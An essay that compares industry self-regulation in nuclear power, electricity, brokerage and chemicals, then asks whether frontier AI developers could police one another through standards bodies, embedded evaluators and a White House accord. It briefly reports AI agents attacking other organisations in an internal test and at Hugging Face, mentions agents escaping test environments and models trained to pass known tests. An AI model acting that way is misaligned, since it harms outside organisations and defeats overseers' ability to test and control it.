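In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the public lost trust in every company that ran a nuclear plant, including the careful ones. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Bill Lee of Duke Power, who led the effort, later said utilities had realised that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us" (NEI Insight, 1999). *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how this shared fate changed the industry.

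Suppose a repair at one badly run plant would cost $30 million and cut the chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand. An accident would cost the plant's owner $10 billion and each of 21 other companies $2 billion, because the public would turn against all of them. The repair is worth only $10 million to the owner but $42 million to the others combined, so they have a good reason to press for it and even to lend engineers. These figures leave out the losses of people who live near the plant, which none of the companies would count.

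The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its own workings in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors they have, supply most of its budget of about $110 million a year. Chief executives of the member companies sit on its board.

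The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, and its 2011 report describes an INPO inspection. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks on data from the plant, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up and reviewing the findings. A third of them worked permanently for INPO, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. Members of this last group were hard to fool because they spent most of the year running similar plants. The team looked at management and training as well as equipment, and watched operators handle emergencies on a simulator.

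INPO has since lightened its visits to good plants. Full reviews now alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of only four people. INPO sends more people if a plant's data raise concerns. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, provided the data reveal a plant's decline early enough.

INPO scores each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's score. When the commission wrote, about 40% of plants scored 1, another 40 to 50% scored 2, and 10 to 15% scored 3 or 4. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 was supposed to trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants that scored 1.

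In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear reactors in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio. He was responsible for both, so the annual meeting may explain part of the difference, though a reactor would probably get more of an executive's attention anyway.

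A good INPO score also lowers a plant's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a utility-owned company that insures plants against damage to their own property. NEIL once had to read the scores at INPO's office, but INPO now supplies copies of its evaluation reports. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and by 2011 none had tried. Federal rules require plant owners to carry property insurance, so suspension from INPO could threaten a company's ability to operate, even though no law requires membership.

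INPO can take a complaint to a company's chief executive, then to the board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. Only the NRC can legally order a plant to close. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems and makes sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a company fails to report.

The two bodies used these powers together at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO inspected again, met the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent letters. The NRC ordered a shutdown in March 1987. When the company submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The Deepwater Horizon commission treats this as the moment the industry learned how powerful INPO was. But the plant had kept running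 for more than two years after INPO's first report, until the NRC ordered it to close.

### How much of the safety gain can INPO claim?

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. The commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s and a sixfold fall in the rate of radiation accidents. But INPO itself reports that emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, and that its plan to halve serious operating and equipment failures from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

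The blogger Jack Devanney gives INPO most of the credit and the NRC very little. He argues that INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look, and that federal law on nuclear accidents had made the plants insure one another. But the companies had shared accident costs since 1975, four years before they founded INPO, so the law can't be the whole explanation. David Victor, a professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues in the Los Angeles Times that INPO works because it keeps learning separate from punishment. He also thinks industries regulate themselves partly because they fear that government will otherwise regulate them more harshly.

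INPO's effect is hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its own requirements for control rooms, operator training and emergency planning. Later, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and companies with many reactors bought plants from companies with one or two. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associates deregulation and consolidation with a 10% improvement in operating performance. Since every American operator belongs to INPO, researchers also cannot compare members with similar plants outside it.

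Meltdowns are too rare to show whether INPO made plants safer. American plants had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and have run for about 4,500 since without another meltdown. If the risk had never changed, a single meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years would have had a 10% chance of falling in the first 500. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for INPO, because the companies founded it in response to the accident, so the accident was bound to come first.

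Critics point to problems that INPO has missed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it in time. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused both of inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has questioned whether industry funding compromises INPO. The NRC's own oversight was also sometimes weak. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants, some of them long after the NRC had declared the issue resolved.

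INPO keeps its plant reports secret so that staff will speak frankly. That's a good reason, but secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether plants with bad scores go on to have more trouble, which would be the best test of the scores. INPO very probably made plants safer, but nobody can say whether it accounts for a tenth of the improvement or most of it.

### Electricity tried voluntary standards first

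In November 1965, a badly set relay in Ontario started a blackout that left 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without power. Power companies responded in 1968 by founding what became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote standards for running the grid. These companies depended on each other even more than nuclear operators did, because a failure on one company's lines can spread to its neighbours within minutes. Even so, NERC could not punish a company that ignored its standards.

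On 14 August 2003, power lines belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into trees that the company had not cut back. Its alarm software had failed, so the operators didn't understand what was happening. About 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found several violations of NERC's standards, but nobody could be fined for them. Their first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, which NERC had been asking Congress to do since the late 1990s.

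The Energy Policy Act of 2005 kept the industry's experts and backed them with government power. Engineers from the industry draft a standard, and power companies, large customers and other interested groups vote on it. If two-thirds approve, it goes to NERC's board, whose trustees must be independent of the industry, and then to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can approve the standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself.

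Six regional bodies audit the companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review. The Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and FERC has since raised the limit for inflation. FERC approves NERC's budget, which electricity users fund through charges on their suppliers.

The first 83 standards became compulsory in June 2007. After a blackout in Florida the following year, Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement. No North American blackout since June 2007 has been as large as those of 1965 and 2003, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the standards work. There were two such blackouts in the 42 years before the standards took effect, and at that rate there would be about a 40% chance of seeing none in the 19 years since.

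NERC's worst failure came where it had no binding standard. After a freeze disabled power stations across Texas in February 2011, staff from FERC and NERC recommended that generators protect their equipment against the cold, much as Texas officials had after a freeze in 1989. NERC issued voluntary guidance. It started work on a compulsory standard only after another cold spell in 2018, and had not finished when a far worse freeze hit in February 2021. More than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses lost power, and at least 210 people died. A joint inquiry by FERC and NERC found that 81% of the failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures the equipment was meant to withstand.

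Some of this was outside NERC's control. Fuel problems, mainly with natural gas, caused nearly a third of the failures, and NERC has no authority over gas producers. It also cannot order anyone to build more power stations. NERC did have standards for emergency operations, and they seem to have helped the Texas grid operator cut customers off in time to prevent a total collapse that might have lasted for weeks.

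The first compulsory cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023, nearly twelve years after the Texas recommendation and a few months after another freeze had forced power cuts in the Southeast. Grid operators ordered no cuts during the storms of January 2024, though those storms were milder. Rulemaking is likely to be slow when companies vote on rules they will have to pay for. But FERC, the public overseer, shares the blame, because it could have ordered NERC to write a cold-weather standard in 2011 and didn't.

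### Brokers under federal supervision

In 1938 Congress let stockbrokers' associations regulate their members, provided that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised them. The main association, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. Members' fees supply most of its annual budget of over $1 billion. It examines each firm at least once every four years and searches trading records for signs of manipulation. It can fine or suspend a member, expel a firm, or bar a person from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

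Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, but the Council on Foreign Relations article *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) reports continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest of their own. The article discusses FINRA because Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar body for AI.

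Brokers have less reason than nuclear operators to police one another. One broker's fraud rarely ruins the rest, and some misconduct benefits the whole industry at its customers' expense. In 1994, two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found a pattern in trading data that NASD already had. Dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market NASD then ran, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept a wide gap between the prices at which dealers bought and sold shares. The SEC censured NASD in 1996 for failing to police its market and had it commit $100 million to better enforcement.

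FINRA punishes far more people than INPO or NERC does. In 2016 it brought more than 1,400 disciplinary cases, imposed fines of over $170 million, expelled 24 firms and barred more than 500 people. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine so far. By 2024, its annual fines had fallen to roughly $60 million. These figures are hard to interpret because fines can fall when brokers behave better or when the regulator looks less closely.

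Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) came closer to measuring behaviour in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, using records that FINRA publishes. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the data, but it also lets many repeat offenders stay in business.

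FINRA also missed the largest frauds of its time. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a brokerage that FINRA oversaw. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Bernard Madoff, whose fraud was larger, had held senior posts at NASD. He ran the fraud through an advisory business outside FINRA's jurisdiction, but FINRA's examiners had visited his brokerage for years. The SEC had more power than FINRA and missed both frauds too.

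Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Salt Lake City, has challenged FINRA's power to expel member firms. A FINRA panel ruled in 2022 that Alpine had charged its customers improper fees, including $5,000 a month just to keep an account, and ordered the firm expelled. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of violating an interim order and began a faster procedure, under which an expulsion would take effect before the SEC could review it. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution doesn't allow a private body to wield government power without government control.

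In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. Congress has made FINRA membership compulsory, so expulsion puts a broker out of business, and a later SEC ruling might come too late to save it. The court left open Alpine's wider claim that FINRA's officials hold their posts unconstitutionally, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

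The ruling was preliminary and doesn't stop FINRA from fining or investigating anyone. But it suggests that a private body can't quickly shut down a firm that is legally required to be a member, unless a public agency can act just as quickly.

### Responsible Care, a programme without sanctions

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1989. Like the nuclear operators, chemical companies had found that the public blamed all of them for one company's accident. Favourable opinion of the American industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

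Members had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves once a year, and no outsider had to check. One board member called the enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

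King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether self-regulation could work without sanctions. They used emissions reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had required since 1987, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. To account for toxicity, they weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that companies had to report by law. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how dirty it was by how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction.

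Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies, possibly because they had the most to learn. Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members sped up their improvement after 1990. King and Lenox suspect that some companies used membership to hide poor performance, because outsiders couldn't tell a careful member from a careless one.

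The evidence that Responsible Care did harm is tentative. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared only with its own past, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not make members cut emissions faster.

Two later papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed effects. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that it cut accidents by more than half. An explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas routine emissions mostly go unnoticed. If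 both estimates are right, members policed one another mainly on problems at one company that would hurt the others.

By 2002 the association had added a compulsory security code with outside verification to the programme, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later required independent certification of members' management systems.

Lobbying also handicaps a trade association as a safety inspector. INPO stays out of public campaigns for nuclear power to protect its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, wrote safety standards for offshore drilling and spent years opposing a federal rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system. The Deepwater Horizon commission therefore wanted the oil industry to create an independent body like INPO, but the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety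 inside the Petroleum Institute.

### Conditions for success

Five conditions appear to matter most. The table gives the position of each body, with Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s.

| Condition | INPO | NERC | FINRA | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes, 22 | No, well over 1,000 companies must comply | No, more than 3,000 firms | Partly, 130 to 160 companies in the study |
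| A shared fate after one accident | Strong | Strong, because failures spread along the grid | Weak | Strong for accidents, weak for routine pollution |
| Agreed measures of safety | Good for daily operation, indirect for meltdowns | Good for most grid operations, absent for cold weather until 2023 | Good for keeping rules, poor for hidden fraud | Poor, since the codes set no targets |
| Power to exclude | Suspension, which would endanger a plant's insurance | None in practice, so it relies on fines | Yes, but SEC review may have to come first | On paper only |
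| A regulator able to step in | NRC | FERC | SEC | None that enforced the codes |
| Record | Large improvement, cause uncertain | No repeat of 2003, but a deadly failure in 2021 | Many punishments, many repeat offenders, major frauds missed | No faster fall in pollution, probably fewer accidents |

INPO comes closest to meeting all five conditions and probably has the best record. But four cases are too few to show which conditions made the difference, since there would be 32 combinations even if each condition were simply present or absent. NERC's experience suggests that a body that can impose large fines doesn't need the power to exclude members, which matters because nobody can expel a utility that a city depends on.

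We can learn a little more from changes within a single body than from comparisons between industries. NERC, for example, had much the same members and the same grid before and after its standards became compulsory. But the 2003 blackout also frightened companies into taking more care, so they might have cut back their trees without the threat of a fine. INPO has the same problem. Industries also don't adopt self-regulation at random. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, so a simple comparison with other industries could make the codes look worse than they are.

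A regulator able to step in has the broadest support of the five. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King summarises the research and finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigning groups or the threat of government regulation. The commission describes two failures where that threat was weak. From 2004, the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman ended during the 2008 crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Also in 2008, a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash, a waste that regulators had left to a voluntary industry plan. These examples may exaggerate the pattern, because commissions investigate disasters and are much less likely to examine voluntary schemes that worked.

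## Could frontier AI developers regulate one another?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on safety practices, helps fund research, and gives members a way to warn one another about security weaknesses and dangerous capabilities. Nuclear operators similarly share warnings through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which also inspects and scores its members. The Forum does not inspect or score its members, and it cannot fine them or make them hold back a model. A developer that stays out loses very little. In 2026 the heads of some of these companies began to ask for something stronger.

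### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), Hassabis asked the United States to create a standards body modeled on FINRA. The federal government would oversee it, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would submit such a model for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a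 developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market, even if it was open or came from abroad. Less capable models would be exempt. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

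The compulsory stage would be very close to a licence, but the permission would come from a body that could pay engineers more than a government agency can. Defining frontier models by what they can do also avoids Ball's objection to thresholds based on computing power, though someone would have to test each model to determine whether the testing requirement applies to it.

The plan has some gaps. "Up to 30 days" sets no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before launch. A review before release would also miss models that a company uses only internally, which can still do harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations during an internal test. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the developers had to agree, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

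### A plan with the government, then one without it

Three days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator based on FINRA, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. An executive order alone could not have done much to carry out such a plan. A president can tell federal agencies not to buy untested models, but would generally need an act of Congress to stop a private company from releasing one.

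On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the plan.

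*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds details from the same report and later ones. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order, probably the plan Bessent had worked on, failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

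A body that companies could leave, with no public agency above it, would be more like NERC before its standards became compulsory than like FINRA.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders, from organisations such as METR, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

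Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said that by November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators.

Because residents are there during training, they can learn things that visitors can't. They could notice that managers had ignored a warning or cut a test short, whereas a visiting team may get a finished model for a few weeks. Having residents would also help with any agreement to slow down, since a company is more likely to hold back if someone it trusts can confirm that its rivals are doing the same.

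Bank supervisors, however, work for the government and have legal powers. Embedded evaluators are there at the company's invitation, and the company can limit what they see. thezvi argues that companies have already done this, denying evaluators the full access of an employee to protect their intellectual property. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor also argues that the evaluators aren't independent enough. A contract that the company couldn't cancel early and that let evaluators publish their findings would answer part of his objection.

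### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these arrangements that all the main American developers have signed. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

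- The company monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor independently checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board reviews the audit reports and makes the company act on them.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes a line from the accord that leaves open the possibility of regulation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". AP also notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

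CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

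Under this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The phrase "internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own. An honest auditor could then give a good report to a company with weak standards, whereas INPO scores every nuclear plant on the same scale. The dates still improve on the September text, because a missed deadline is easier to spot than a broken promise to be careful.

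The table shows how far each arrangement had got by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Public overseer | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023 | None | No |
| Hassabis's standards body | A proposal | The federal government | Yes, once the tests became compulsory |
| Bessent plan | Press reports only; apparently stalled | Probably a federal agency | Unclear |
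| Standards Authority | OpenAI has confirmed the talks; the name, timetable and design come from press reports | None, according to those reports | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | At work in Anthropic; OpenAI has promised to accept them | None | No, but they could report a broken commitment |
| White House accord | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December | A federal task force discusses progress with the companies | No |

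### Do the conditions for success hold?

Experience in nuclear power, electricity and finance suggests five conditions for successful self-regulation. Frontier AI easily meets one of them, a small number of members. Victor points out that a handful of companies could cover most of the frontier market, and he would start with the large ones operating in the United States and expand from there.

A small club has trouble finding inspectors, though. INPO borrows many of its inspectors from other utilities, but Victor expects few AI companies to lend out key employees or risk leaking their secrets. He would instead hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay. That could work, but permanent inspectors may fall behind the newest methods.

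AI developers share one another's fate less than nuclear utilities did, because they compete for the same customers. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so nobody could win customers from the owner of Three Mile Island. Suppose a rival's AI agents destroy a hospital's records. New rules and public distrust cost Larch, the hypothetical developer, $2 billion, but it gains $3 billion in business from customers who leave the rival. Larch comes out $1 billion ahead, so it has little financial reason to prevent the next such accident.

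No number of new customers could compensate a developer for a disaster that led governments to halt all frontier training. Developers therefore have a strong reason to help prevent one another's worst accidents, but a weaker reason to police the smaller failures that might give early warning. The chemical companies in Responsible Care seem to have behaved this way.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face prompted the Federal Trade Commission to open an investigation into several leading developers, and Amodei to urge every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. But Victor doubted that any incident so far was bad enough to produce a serious system of self-regulation. Soon afterwards, the companies signed an accord that carried no penalties, which suggests he was right.

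AI developers have few agreed measures of safety. As the Council on Foreign Relations paper points out, benchmarks stop being useful once every model scores near the top, and a certificate describes a system that may change before the next test. INPO couldn't measure the chance of a meltdown directly either, so it looked at how well people ran the plant each day. An AI body could record how often agents escape from a test environment, how long staff take to notice, and how many known faults remain unrepaired. Companies would have to count these things in the same way, so the Standards Authority's most useful product might be common rules for reporting incidents.

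It is also unclear who could exclude a developer. Nobody can under the accord. The members of the Standards Authority might be able to, but they would be judging a competitor. Hassabis thinks recognition as a frontier lab would carry "significant prestige", but prestige may not be enough. If holding back a model would cost Larch $3 billion, and expulsion would cost it $500 million in business from cautious banks, Larch would release the model and accept expulsion.

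Suspension from INPO is more serious because it threatens the insurance that a plant needs to operate. The nearest equivalent in AI would be the loss of computing power. Nvidia, which signed the accord, could refuse to sell chips to an expelled developer, but it would lose a large customer, and a boycott organised by that developer's rivals could break antitrust law. Governments could more easily make expulsion more serious by buying AI only from members in good standing.

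Finally, no federal regulator is ready to step in as the NRC does for INPO. The FTC comes closest, because it can act against companies that deceive the public, so a developer that falsely claims to follow the accord takes a legal risk. This protection is narrow because it covers false claims rather than dangerous models, and a company can avoid the risk by promising less. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that government no longer seems able to intervene credibly. The new Congress could change that, as could California if its legislators adopt the proposed power to halt a model.

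### Five questions of design

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body like FINRA could work. They raise five unresolved questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement, which they treat as requirements for its design, not as reasons to delay. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

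They worry that industry funding would create the same conflicts of interest as issuer-pays credit ratings. They propose giving three jobs to separate organisations with separate funding: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing equipment, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies would not fund the definitions but could pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group known for its AI benchmarks.

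This is better than Hassabis's plan, in which industry would fund most of the work. It is also affordable, because writing standards costs much less than running large tests. Paying a hundred experts $500,000 a year each would cost $50 million a year, which a government or a group of foundations could pay. The experts would still have to resist offers of better-paid jobs at the companies.

Access for evaluators is harder to secure. Companies now admit them at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. Embedding evaluators reduces this problem at companies that accept them, but only a law or a binding contract could give evaluators a right to stay. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, since most people who can test frontier models properly work in the private sector. Hassabis's plan to offer competitive salaries would help, as would Victor's idea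 of recruiting engineers who already care about safety.

According to the paper, no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI evaluation, by contrast, might uncover a new way to attack a power grid, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. If security agencies took control of that body, it would no longer be an independent protector of public safety, but without their involvement, dangerous abilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them.

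Hassabis would involve the National Labs, which already do classified work on nuclear weapons. The labs could run the most sensitive tests and publish only whether a model passed. Outsiders would have to take the results on trust, but publishing the details of a successful attack would be worse.

The authors also doubt that allies in Europe and Asia would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, argues that other countries may be more likely to accept an independent system than one run by the US government alone. Both could be right, because other governments might prefer a private body to an American agency and still want a say in running it. Victor notes that a global organisation modelled on INPO now helps to review nearly every nuclear reactor in the world, which offers some encouragement.

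Legitimacy at home is a separate problem. The public would have reason to distrust a body in which the largest developers helped to write rules for their smaller competitors. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel. The authors give a weaker reason. They think the public would distrust a body that tested for what companies and security agencies feared while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. But a body that took on all of these might do none of them well, and elected governments are better placed to decide what to do about jobs and inequality.

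### Would a compulsory body be constitutional?

Hassabis's second stage would let a non-governmental body keep a product off the American market. Frazier's paper *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026) examines whether the Constitution would allow that. He sees a serious argument for delegating authority to private experts, because the government knows less about AI than the developers do and makes rules too slowly. But he warns that self-regulation has failed repeatedly in the past, and that its advocates may underestimate the constitutional barriers.

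The main barrier is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a New Deal law that let the producers of most of the country's coal help set working hours for the other producers. The Court objected that the law gave some companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised system in which producers proposed prices and a public commission made the decisions. A private body can therefore help regulate an industry if a public agency keeps control.

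Litigation over horse racing shows how much government control over a private regulator courts may demand. In 2020 Congress put a private authority in charge of the sport's safety and anti-doping rules, under FTC supervision. A federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and another appeals court upheld the amended law. In 2024 the first court accepted the amended rulemaking arrangement but objected to the authority's enforcement power. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to reconsider these cases after it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that relies on a private administrator.

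A private regulatory body that AI developers had to join would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge if a federal agency could rewrite its rules and reverse its decisions. The agency would also have to act quickly. If the body blocked a developer's main product, the developer could cite the Alpine ruling and demand that the agency review the decision before it took effect, while officials would want the model held back during the review.

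The agency would then need some of the expertise that the private body was supposed to provide instead, but much less than if it did all the testing itself, because it might have to review only a few dozen decisions a year about a handful of developers.

A purely voluntary body largely avoids this problem because the government gives it no power. Under the reported plans, the Standards Authority would be fairly safe from this kind of constitutional challenge, but it could not force a developer to hold back a model.

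### Can voluntary rules reach every developer?

Writing for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026, former Treasury official Graham Steele argued that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. NERC's early history supports his argument. Victor would reply that companies can start learning about new dangers without waiting for Congress to set penalties. He also fears that agreement will be harder to reach later, when there are more firms in more countries.

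Amodei thinks one company's good example can spread to others without rules. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Companies that compete for the same researchers therefore have an incentive to adopt such practices, though a recruit may have told Anthropic what it wanted to hear, as thezvi suggests. The incentive is much weaker for a company that can hire people who don't care about safety.

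Besides setting an example, Amodei called on governments in September to make other frontier companies accept embedded evaluators. In November he went further and asked for legislation, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (as quoted by thezvi).

The companies that volunteer are also likely to be the ones that would have taken some care anyway. A peer body could help them learn from one another's mistakes, but in the earlier example of five developers, nearly all of the risk came from the reckless one. Reducing that risk requires power over a developer that doesn't want to join.

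## Does competition between jurisdictions improve AI rules?

A government can compel a developer that won't join a voluntary body to follow its rules, but the developer may be able to choose which government it deals with. Some economists think this kind of choice improves government, because people leave places that serve them badly for places that serve them well.

Charles Tiebout set out the argument in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Suppose one town has good schools and high taxes, and its neighbour has basic schools and low taxes. Families who value schooling will pay the higher taxes, but most people without children won't. Each town ends up with the services its residents want, and officials learn from these moves what people will pay for.

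For this to work, people must be able to move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from, and not depend on a job in a particular place. One town's actions must also not affect its neighbours. Tiebout accepted that towns with large spillovers between them might need some form of joint government.

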